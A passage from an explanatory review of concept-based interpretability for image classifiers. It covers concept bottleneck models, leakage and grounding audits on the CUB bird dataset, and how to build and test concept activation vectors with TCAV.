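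Raman and colleagues (2024) added the missing control. For the birds, they blacked out pixels within 30% of the image width from the centre of a part, except those closer to another part. For COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they instead used the bounding boxes of objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Dataset and model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
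| CUB, concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

In the first row, covering the right part produced a change of 0.113, and covering an unrelated part had nearly the same effect. Without that control, the change would have looked like modest dependence on the right part. Filling the masks with the average colour instead of black gave similar results. For tails, even the largest masks barely changed predictions that started with at least 75% confidence.

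Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs partly because their locality leakage was lower on synthetic images. On photographs, however, the CEM's scores hardly changed whatever part of the image was masked, which Saralajew and colleagues interpret as insensitivity to the concept's region.

On the synthetic images, the choice of measure also changes which model appears better grounded. Each position in these images holds either a square or a triangle, independently of the others, so there is no shortcut to learn. A seven-layer CBM with perfect accuracy had a locality leakage of 1.000, the worst possible value, while a CEM had 0.724. But relevant masking changed the CBM's scores by 0.500 and irrelevant masking by only 0.052, compared with 0.380 and 0.355 for the CEM. The CEM is therefore better grounded by locality leakage but much worse by masking. Locality leakage reflects the most harmful change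 a search can find, which may never occur in a photograph, so masking is the better guide to what a model uses in ordinary images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later models score much higher when their training includes an explicit incentive to use the right region. Yan and colleagues compared their model, which they trained with region masks, with twelve other CBMs. They gave every model the same pretrained network and computed Grad-CAM maps for all of them. They also relaxed CTS, so that the window only has to touch the annotated region. These are some of their results for CUB:

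| Model | Species accuracy | CTS |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential CBM | 79.7% | 56.2% |
| Joint CBM | 57.1% | 53.1% |
| CEM | 79.6% | 47.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' prototype model | 85.6% | 27.6% |
| Yan and colleagues' model | 86.0% | 98.4% |
| The same model without region training (one run) | 86.2% | 17.8% |

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, who used different networks and maps and a different rule for a hit. The last two rows of the table show that region training raised CTS by about 80 points but changed species accuracy by less than one point, while the model's average precision on concepts stayed at about 32%. A developer could not have determined from either accuracy measure which version's concept predictions traced back to the right image regions.

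Scores also vary with the task. An older CBM that scored 34.3% on the birds scored 91.3% on CelebA, a set of face photographs. Small regions are the hardest. Across five datasets, when the region covered less than 1% of the image, Yan and colleagues' model hit it 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for the three older models they tested.

Concept maps can become much better at locating a part while the model's dependence on that part increases much less. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, studied CBMs that get their concept labels from pretrained models instead of people. On CUB, the highlighted area of the map contained the right part for 54% and 65% of concepts in two earlier models and for 72% in their own. When they blacked out the part's bounding box, concept scores kept 90% and 87% of their value in the earlier models and 79% in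 the new one. On a set of animal photographs, the new model's maps contained the right part for 82% of concepts, yet its scores kept 88% of their value when the part was blacked out.

One reason for the gap may be that Jeon and colleagues trained their model to match a quantity nearly identical to a Grad-CAM map, then evaluated it with Grad-CAM. Yan and colleagues' training also acts directly on the values that Grad-CAM displays. Removal is therefore a more independent test of both models than Grad-CAM. Jeon and colleagues describe no control region, so even the drops they measured may partly reflect general damage to the image.

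Models without region training still do poorly on the share of relevance (EPG). Alshami and colleagues tested six versions of supervised CBMs with Grad-CAM and found an average EPG of 0.26 to 0.40 on CUB, 0.11 to 0.17 on PartImageNet and 0.06 to 0.07 on Pascal-Part. CUB's higher scores probably reflect a larger target, because it has outlines of whole birds but only points for their parts, while the other two datasets have outlines of object parts.

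These numbers also depend heavily on the method used to produce the map. The same standard CBM scored 0.280 on CUB with Grad-CAM, 0.652 with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a map of fine detail, and 0.219 with the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. One of the six models came last under Grad-CAM but tied for first under the gradient-times-pixel method. An EPG therefore means little unless the method is named, and a small difference between two models may disappear under another method. Deciding which map is right requires models whose evidence is known in advance, such as those with planted shortcuts.

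### Whether context is legitimate evidence

All these measures count it as a fault when a model uses evidence outside the concept's region, but context is often good evidence. If grass hides a bird's legs, a birdwatcher who recognises the species still knows their colour, and a model that does the same gives a correct answer. When a dataset labels hidden parts, a model has to use context to predict them, and Raman and colleagues suspect that this is why tail predictions persisted under large masks.

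They reply that such a score reflects correlations rather than the presence of the concept, which defeats the purpose of a concept-based explanation. Suppose a model predicts yellow legs because it has already recognised the species, and the explanation then lists yellow legs as a reason for the species prediction. Anyone reading the explanation would count the legs as separate evidence for the species, although the yellow-legs prediction adds none.

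Correction also becomes less effective, as in the "curved beak" example. Yan and colleagues add that correcting a score does not change the evidence the concept predictor uses, so the predictor can repeat the mistake on the next photograph.

Context also becomes unreliable when conditions change. SUB tests this directly with synthetic bird images that replace a species' usual attribute with a new one. Alshami and colleagues found that models trained on CUB detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and stopped predicting the old one in 50% to 61%. The models largely kept predicting the species' normal appearance even when the image clearly showed something different. Some of the failures may be due to the unfamiliar look of synthetic images.

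The objection does expose a weakness in removal tests. A model might use the tail whenever it is visible and use the chest only when something covers the tail. Covering the tail would then hardly change the score, just as if the model never used the tail. The rule "A or B" has this property, since s stays at 1 when only one cue disappears. Replacing the tail with one of another colour is more informative, because a model that uses visible tails should respond to the change.

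Context is thus reasonable evidence when the user wants the best guess about a hidden part and knows that it is a guess. Using context is much harder to defend when the part is visible but doesn't affect the prediction, or when an explanation presents the score as if the part had been detected in the image.

### What a map in the right place does not prove

Concepts can share a region, so CTS counts a hit for "striped wing" whenever the map peaks on the wing, even if the score depends on the wing's brown colour. Huang and colleagues sorted the bird concepts into ten groups, each with its own region, and no measure based on regions can distinguish concepts in the same group. Their training method encourages the concepts in a group to use the same location. Telling colour from pattern requires images in which only one of them changes.

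A map can also peak in the right place when the information comes from elsewhere in the image. Each cell in a late layer combines signals from a large part of the image, often all of it, so the cell at the wing's position may contain information about the head. Transformers exchange information between all patches of an image, which may be one reason they had the lowest CTS among Huang and colleagues' standard CBMs.

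An experiment by Yan and colleagues shows that two versions of a model can produce almost equally good maps but differ in how much their concept scores depend on the highlighted regions. Part of their training rewards the model when removing the right region lowers the score more than removing a control region does. Leaving this part out changed CTS by about one point at most on each of six datasets. But removing the right region then lowered the score by an average of only 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.20 to 3.26 under the full training. Removing control regions lowered the score by at most 0.21 in either version.

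Some designs prevent distant information from reaching a location. In their 2026 audit of bird models, Saralajew and colleagues computed each concept score from a single small patch. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues cut the image into segments before the network processes it and encode each segment separately, so a segment's features cannot describe pixels outside it. The class score is a weighted sum over the segments, which gives each segment's contribution without a saliency method, although the weights still depend on the other segments in the image.

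## What species-level concept labels teach a model about birds

Most of the misplaced concepts described so far come from models trained on CUB, and a good part of the problem comes from how researchers prepared its labels. For each photograph, a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, recorded whether the bird had each of 312 attributes, such as "red belly". These per-image concept labels also included how certain the worker was of each answer, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely).

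Koh and colleagues considered the workers' answers too noisy to use directly. Some attributes are hard to tell apart, so one worker may call a belly red and another may call it rufous, a reddish brown. They replaced the answers with each species' majority vote, then dropped every attribute present in fewer than 10 species. This left 112 attributes in 28 groups, such as wing colour.

Majority voting produces class-level concept labels, which are identical for every image of a species. Koh and colleagues acknowledged exceptions, such as hidden parts and differences between sexes or ages, but judged the approximation mostly true. Voting can also remove an attribute that nearly every photograph shows. If workers call a species' belly red in 45% of photographs and rufous in another 45%, neither colour passes half, so the species gets neither label.

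### A lookup table for species

Each species has its own combination of the 112 labels, so a model that recognises the species can predict every label correctly from the species alone, without detecting a beak or a belly in the photograph. In terms of the two-cue example, any cue that identifies the species predicts all of its concept labels in every training photograph.

The list of class-level concept labels also identifies the species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that replacing all predicted concepts with their class-level labels reduces species classification error on CUB to 0%.

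In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues instead tried to predict the species from the workers' original answers. They gave three kinds of classifier the per-image labels for the same 112 attributes, without the photograph. The best of them, a small neural network, identified the species correctly for 37.5% of the photographs, even though the species-level labels for those attributes determine the species completely. Reported accuracies for widely used CBMs and CEMs are 70% or more.

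A model that uses its concepts properly can score above 37.5%, because some of the workers' answers are wrong and a yes-or-no answer omits detail that a network can detect, such as how curved a beak is. Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as the middle of an approximate range. A model that reaches 72% may be using legitimate detail, but the annotated concepts alone do not explain its accuracy.

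### Where the two sets of labels disagree

The per-image and class-level labels agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers with the highest certainty, about 55% of the pairs, agreement rose to just 84%. This suggests that uncertain answers don't cause most of the disagreement.

Class-level labels can disagree with the annotations of individual images for three reasons. A bird's legs may be out of view, for example, while the class-level label still gives their colour. Voting removes real variation within a species. Workers also make mistakes, and one described a bird's body and tail from a photograph that shows only its head.

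In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the concept as present but the class-level label is "absent". Variation within species, split votes and workers who mark too many concepts can all explain these cases, but hidden parts cannot, since they produce the opposite pattern. The audit has no second annotation of each photograph, so it cannot separate the three possible causes.

A concept predictor that exactly matched the workers' annotations would score about 82% against the class-level labels. CBMs trained on the class-level labels score 95% to 97%, and Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can get so far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species. Their argument is sound for hidden parts, but 82% is not an exact limit, because a model that correctly identified a visible feature would agree with the class-level label where the label was right and the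 worker was wrong.

High accuracy is also easy to reach here, because most of the labels are "absent". Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent at about 1 to 9, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right on most pairs.

### What the concept scores contain

A concept score can contain information about the species even if the model learned it without species labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with handwritten digits. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no 4s or 5s. Both labels were always "absent", so they gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network could still predict this from the two scores with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The scores were probabilities that varied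 with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and this resemblance helped distinguish odd digits from even ones.

CEMs give the class predictor far more than probabilities. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed them for concept lists that are too short to determine the class. For each concept i, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ᵢ for "present" and c⁻ᵢ for "absent". It also computes a probability pᵢ from both vectors and mixes them:

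cᵢ = pᵢ c⁺ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) c⁻ᵢ

With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the class predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while the user sees 112 probabilities. To correct a concept, the user sets pᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the method corrects each concept with a probability of 25%, so that the class predictor learns to respond to corrections.

Both vectors depend on the photograph, so two birds with the same probability for "white wings" can have different vectors. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for this concept, they found one cluster for "present" and one for "absent", with birds of the same species close together within each cluster. They saw this as a sign of a richer representation. It also means that the class predictor can use the "white wings" vector to identify the species.

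Saralajew and colleagues measured this with leakage probes that predict the species. One probe received the concept scores, another received the scores rounded to "present" or "absent", and a third received the CEM's internal vectors.

| Labels and model | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level, CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
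| Class-level, CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Per-image, CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Per-image, CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The difference between the first two columns is the bypass gap, the accuracy that the displayed scores cannot account for. For the CEM, it is 7 points with class-level labels and 15 points with per-image labels. The CBM also has a small gap, but its class predictor receives only concept outputs, so a difference in training is a more likely cause than a hidden channel. The CBM's class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards.

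Rounding is a common remedy for leakage because it removes the fine variation that Mahinpei and colleagues exploited. With per-image labels, it brings the CEM's scores down to 38.8%, close to what the workers' answers support. With class-level labels, it removes almost nothing because the rounded scores still closely match the species' list. Saralajew and colleagues checked this by comparing each set of rounded CEM scores with the 200 lists. The closest list differed in only 3.9 of the 112 positions on average, and it belonged to the correct species 70.5% of the time.

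In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini et al. (2025) distinguish leakage about the class from leakage between concepts, in which the representation of one concept contains extra information about another. They found both in CEMs. A probe for the species measures only the total of the two.

### Four routes for class information

A bypass explains only part of the accuracy, since the displayed scores themselves contain so much information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that let it in:

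- The receptive field is the area of the photograph that can influence one internal feature. In a standard network it covers most or all of the image, so a wing score can depend on the head.
- Shared features serve all concepts at once, which encourages the network to learn features that are useful for many concepts together.
- Scores can depend on the overall strength of the features as well as on their pattern.
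- Joint training lets the species error change the concept scores.

The third route follows from how a standard CBM computes a score. If g is the vector of image features and wᵢ the weights for concept i, then

sᵢ = wᵢ · g = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖g‖ cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the two vectors. Doubling the length of g doubles every concept score, although the features point in the same direction as before. In the CBM that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. This CBM was much less accurate than those in the table above, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

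To compare the other routes, they built a series of models that all score concepts by angle alone. Each model computes a concept's score at every position in the image and keeps the highest. A probe on the finished scores then measures how much they reveal about the species. All the models in this table have separate features for each concept and learned from class-level labels:

| Area behind each feature | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
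|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55% |

The receptive field has the largest effect. Replacing ResNet50 with a network limited to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Some of the lost accuracy came from legitimate evidence, because a small patch can't contain a whole wing pattern or the outline of a bill. The smaller networks also differ from ResNet50 in ways other than receptive field.

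Joint training raises the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowers concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, so the scores predict the species better but the concepts worse. Margeloiu and colleagues had earlier found a related effect in how CBMs use their concepts on CUB. They compared each concept's importance in trained CBMs with its importance in a class predictor given the true concept labels. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training.

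Shared features did not add class information in this series, since replacing the separate features with shared ones lowered both concept accuracy and the probe's accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of the four choices. The series has no jointly trained ResNet50, for example, and no model whose scores depend on feature strength. The results show where class information can enter, but not exactly how much each of the four routes contributes to an ordinary CBM's accuracy.

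With 33-pixel patches and concept-only training, the probe's 43% is close to the 37.5% achievable from the workers' answers. Saralajew and colleagues infer from this that the scores now contain about as much class information as the annotations. Even if the amounts are similar, the scores and annotations may contain different information.

### The head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird

Patches also show where each concept score comes from without a saliency method, because each score depends on a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. Saralajew and colleagues trained this model once with class-level labels and once with per-image labels, then measured how often that patch was centred near the correct part. They used PCK with a tolerance of 0.15, or about 34 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

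| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

The model located head concepts correctly 4.4 times as often as body concepts when trained on class-level labels, compared with 1.3 times as often when trained on per-image labels. With class-level labels, it mostly used patches on the head to predict concepts of the body, wing and tail. The head is highly distinctive for a species, and under these labels recognising the species is enough to predict its belly colour. Using a small patch limits how much of the bird can affect a score, but which patch is most useful for prediction depends on the labels.

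The comparison between per-image and class-level labels is the audit's clearest evidence about labels, because the network, photographs and list of concepts stay the same. Per-image labels brought only a modest improvement. Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as the same colour on the wing and on the belly, and checked whether the winning patch was closer to the right part than to the other one. It was closer to the right part in 57% of cases with per-image labels and 52% with class-level labels, where chance is 50%. Tails and legs were almost always misplaced with both kinds of label. The test included only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

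*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), an earlier study of saliency maps, supports the same conclusion for ordinary CBMs. It found that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. For a Le Conte's sparrow, these concepts included brown upperparts, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head. Their maps would differ if the model used the relevant part of the bird for each concept.

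### What happens when a person corrects a score

Someone who corrects a concept score assumes that the score describes the part they are looking at. Saralajew and colleagues tested this assumption by blurring the part each concept refers to and measuring how much the score fell. As controls, they blurred a random area or an unrelated part.

In the 33-pixel model trained on class-level labels, blurring the named part lowered the score by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. This was 0.355 more than a random blur, but only 0.153 more than blurring an unrelated part. The drop was much larger for head concepts (0.755) than for all others (0.135).

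In the CEM, blurring the named part lowered the concept score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, just 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part did. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user who saw that change would find almost no change in the concept scores to explain it. The two models' score drops are not directly comparable because the models use different scales, networks and image crops, but the CEM's near-zero difference between blurring the named part and blurring an unrelated one does not depend on the scale.

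With class-level labels, a truthful correction can also make the prediction worse. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the black tern, whose underparts are black in most CUB photographs and white in a minority. A CBM trained on the voted labels predicts black underparts even for birds with white underparts, and this leads it to the right species. If a user corrects the concept to white, the model can then misclassify the bird.

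Hidden parts can also cause errors. When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections, they set the concepts of a hidden part to 0, which the class predictor treats as "absent" rather than "unknown". It therefore treats a black tern whose wings are out of view as a bird without black wings. *A Closer Look* applied this practice to photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, and species error rose to more than seven times its original level.

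For visible parts, the simulated corrections use the class-level label, so each one supplies another item from the species' list. Koh and colleagues called their results optimistic because real birds of one species do not always share the same concepts. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly. Their evidence is about whether the score depends on what the person sees, which it must for a correction to be meaningful.

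The audit covers only CUB, and the lookup table depends on how that dataset's labels were made. The knee x-rays have per-image labels, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concepts, and a model cannot get perfect concept accuracy by recognising the grade. Leakage still occurred with the x-rays too, as the experiments with one concept at a time showed.

### The case for keeping some leakage

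*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because most real concept lists are incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it uses information outside the list.

He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Y is the class, X is the image and C is the true concepts. Correcting concept i changes one part of the model's internal values, C̄ᵢ, and leaves the rest, R, unchanged. The mutual information I(A; B | C) measures how much B reveals about A when C is known.

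- Sufficiency means that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The untouched part contains everything about the class that the image shows and the concepts leave out.
- Localization means that C̄ᵢ adds as much information about the class, given the model's other internal values, as the true concept i adds to the other true concepts. This concerns a location among the model's internal values, not in the photograph.

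To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the class error when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones. He tested it on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM, which passes the class predictor 500 unlabelled values along with the 22 concept scores. It identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and its concept predictions were about as good. It also responded well to corrections, which hybrid CBMs without the extra term do not.

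The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five values with the largest weights in each model, and an average of 4.3 matched. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM.

These results show that corrections can be useful despite leakage. They do not show that the concepts are grounded. Every comparison uses class-level labels rather than what is visible in each photograph, so a model could compute its wing score from the bird's head and still do well on all of them.

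Espinosa Zarlenga calls CUB's full list of 112 concepts complete because every species has its own combination of labels, while Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete. It is complete if the concepts are given by the class-level labels. These identify the species, so the image adds no further information about it, I(Y; X | C) = 0, and by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition no leakage is necessary. But the workers' per-image answers make the list incomplete because they leave most species unidentified, and a model that reports only what is visible would need other information to reach 70% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues accept that such information can be useful, but want researchers to identify its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

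Critics also object that users cannot follow the reasoning of a leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage explains its predictions only partially, and that a partial explanation is still useful. In the independent CBM, however, the 22 scores fully determine the predicted species, so a user can retrace how the model reached a wrong answer. The hybrid's answer also depends on 500 unnamed values.

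## Concept directions inside a trained network

Most image classifiers output only a class, with no concept scores to inspect. Their layers compute internal values, called activations, which are not trained to match named concepts. To find out whether a zebra classifier uses stripes, researchers must first work out how its activations represent stripes, if they do. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that uses example images to find a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the network's activations that researchers take to represent a concept. The user must name the concept and supply the examples, unlike in methods that search for concepts without labels.

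Finding a CAV takes four steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and images without it, often random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the concept images, and scale it to length 1.

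The classifier does not change, and the examples need not come from its training data. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search.

Suppose a layer has two activations, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to grass. Two striped examples have the activations (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two plain ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). Grass is equally common in both sets, so the boundary with the widest margin is the line where the stripe activation equals 2. The CAV is (1, 0), which points towards stripes and has no grass component.

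### From a vector to a class

The next step is to test whether moving the activations along this vector raises the score for a class. Write a(x) for the activations of image x, v for the CAV, and hₖ for the part of the network that turns activations into a score for class k. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v

where the gradient ∇hₖ lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) reduces these values to one number, the share of the class's images for which S is positive:

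TCAV score = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

Here is the calculation for four zebra photographs and the CAV (1, 0):

| Photograph | Gradient for stripes | Gradient for grass | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

S is positive for three of the four, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent influence. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a score of 1 means that the concept always helps the class, even if only slightly.

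Any set of images produces a vector, even a random set, so Kim and colleagues recompute each CAV many times, typically 500, with different random images as the negative examples. They keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer. The test cannot detect a mistake that recurs in every repetition. If all the striped examples contain grass, the vector points partly towards grass each time, because every repetition uses the same striped examples.

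TCAV works well when the example images separate the cues. Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on captions that agreed with the picture to different degrees. They measured how much each network relied on the picture by its accuracy on photographs without captions. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers, the two classes they report, closely followed that accuracy. To compute the caption vectors, they shuffled all the other pixels so that no recognisable picture could be confused with the caption.

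### How the examples bring back the ambiguity

Example images often leave the meaning of a CAV ambiguous, just as training images can leave a concept's meaning ambiguous. Suppose the striped animals all stood on grass, so every striped example has the activations (3, 3) and every plain one has (1, 1). The CAV is then (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of stripes and grass, and the probe still separates its examples perfectly.

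The mixed vector can make an unused concept look important. Suppose a classifier responds only to grass and has the gradient (0, 1) on every zebra photograph. S is then always 0 along (1, 0) but always 0.71 along the mixed vector, which gives "striped" a TCAV score of 1. The mixed vector can also hide a concept that the classifier uses. For the four photographs in the table, it gives S values of 1.41, 1.41, −0.71 and −0.35, so the TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

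Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, produced this effect with computer-generated images of coloured, textured shapes. When colour, shape and texture varied independently, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers for the class "striped triangles". They then trained a network on images in which triangles were the only red shapes. In this network, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more similar, and "red" also had a high score for striped triangles.

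Every red shape in the data was a triangle, so red was valid evidence of a triangle, and this network may also have used it. Nicolson and colleagues think this unlikely because the network missed none of the 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, but that result shows only that it could recognise a triangle without red. Testing it on red and blue striped squares would help to settle this, because a network that used red should give the red squares a higher "striped triangle" score.

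How well probes identify concepts depends on how strongly the concepts are correlated in the training data. In tests on language models, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes did about equally well until the correlation between two concepts exceeded 0.5.

TCAV results can also depend on the layer. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Nicolson and colleagues found that probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer they tested. Yet only the vector from a late layer indicated that stripes favoured "tiger" and "leopard", while those from earlier layers suggested no effect. They also scored how well the layers agreed for many pairs of concept and class. For 14% of the ImageNet scores and 23% of those for the generated shapes, at most three quarters of the layers agreed on whether the concept helped or hurt the class.

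### Probes trained without the concept

Researchers often judge a CAV by its probe's accuracy on new images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a probe can be if none of its training images shows the concept. They used ResNet50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, from a dataset called Broden. For each concept, they followed this procedure:

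1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
2. Run the probe on further images without the concept until it has wrongly flagged 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives, labelled as if they showed the concept, from the ordinary images without it.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 new images with the concept and 100 without it.

The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the false-positive probes averaged 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so the standard probes beat chance by 31 percentage points and the false-positive probes by 24.

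If the false positives for "horse" show pastures, the second probe learns to detect pastures. It does well on the test because most horses in the test images also stand on pastures. Ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish a horse detector from a pasture detector when the test images share this correlation with the training images. The training images are even less informative. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable in training, and a layer has far more activations than there were images, so a vast number of boundaries fit the examples equally well.

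The standard and false-positive vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", different objects that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also generated an image to match the "car" vector, and it contained road and vegetation. Both were much less prominent after the researchers removed the component that the vector shared with its false-positive counterpart.

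Some of this similarity follows from the procedure. The false positives come from the standard probe, so their activations already lie on the concept side of its boundary, and both probes use the same ordinary negatives. A false positive for "horse" might also show a cow, whose legs and body have some of the features that a horse probe should detect. The experiment shows that a probe can be accurate without training on examples of its concept, but it does not measure how much of each standard vector is wrong.

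Class accuracy is also a poor check of whether concept activation vectors (CAVs) represent their intended concepts. To build a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, researchers measure an ordinary classifier's activations along a set of CAVs and train a linear classifier on the results. According to *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), such models perform about as well when random directions replace the CAVs.

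### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure for whether a vector represents its concept:

- Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after each test image's background has given way to a random image without the concept. A pasture detector should fail this test.
- The segmentation score divides the probe's output among positions in the image and gives the share of the positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline. It resembles the share of relevance (EPG) for saliency maps.
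- Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's output responds to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If Δa is the resulting change in the activations, robustness is 1 minus the average of |v · Δa| / ‖Δa‖.

They compared several ways to compute a CAV. A segmentation probe learns to match the object's outline at each position, and a mixed probe averages its vector with the standard one. A difference-of-means vector runs from the average activations of the images without the concept to the average of those with it. They also trained versions that give each internal feature the same weight at every position. These results come from a separate run with 50 examples of each kind, so the standard probe's accuracy differs slightly from the 81% above:

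| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Standard, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mixed, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |
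| Segmentation, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

On random backgrounds, the standard probe did little better than guessing. Segmentation probes were the best aligned but the worst at ordinary detection, and they need outlines of the objects. Using the same weights at every position improved the standard probe on all four measures without these drawbacks. With separate weights for each position, the probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of sky.

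The best hard accuracy was only 60.7%. It may be low partly because objects look unnatural on random backgrounds, which would affect every probe. The robustness figures need more caution, because a random vector would also score close to 1. In a space with so many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. Robustness is therefore informative only alongside a measure on which a random vector would score poorly.

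Imperfect vectors can still capture part of a concept. ResNet50 distinguishes 117 breeds of dog, and moving its activations along the "dog" vector raised the scores for these breeds about 70% of the time. Scores for most other classes rose close to 50% of the time. This pattern appeared with every type of probe in the layer that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied, but was missing in several other late layers.

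### Noise and the difference of means

A probe's vector can be wrong even when the concept is not correlated with anything else. Suppose one activation measures stripes plus brightness, and another measures brightness alone. The best stripe detector subtracts the second from the first to cancel the brightness, so its vector is (0.71, −0.71). But adding stripes to an image changes only the first activation, so the true concept direction is (1, 0). If a class score equals the second activation, S is −0.71 along the probe's vector on every image, and TCAV would wrongly indicate that stripes lower the class score.

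Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern-based CAV to avoid this. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is the difference-of-means vector:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

In the example, brightness has the same average in both sets and disappears from the difference, which leaves (1, 0).

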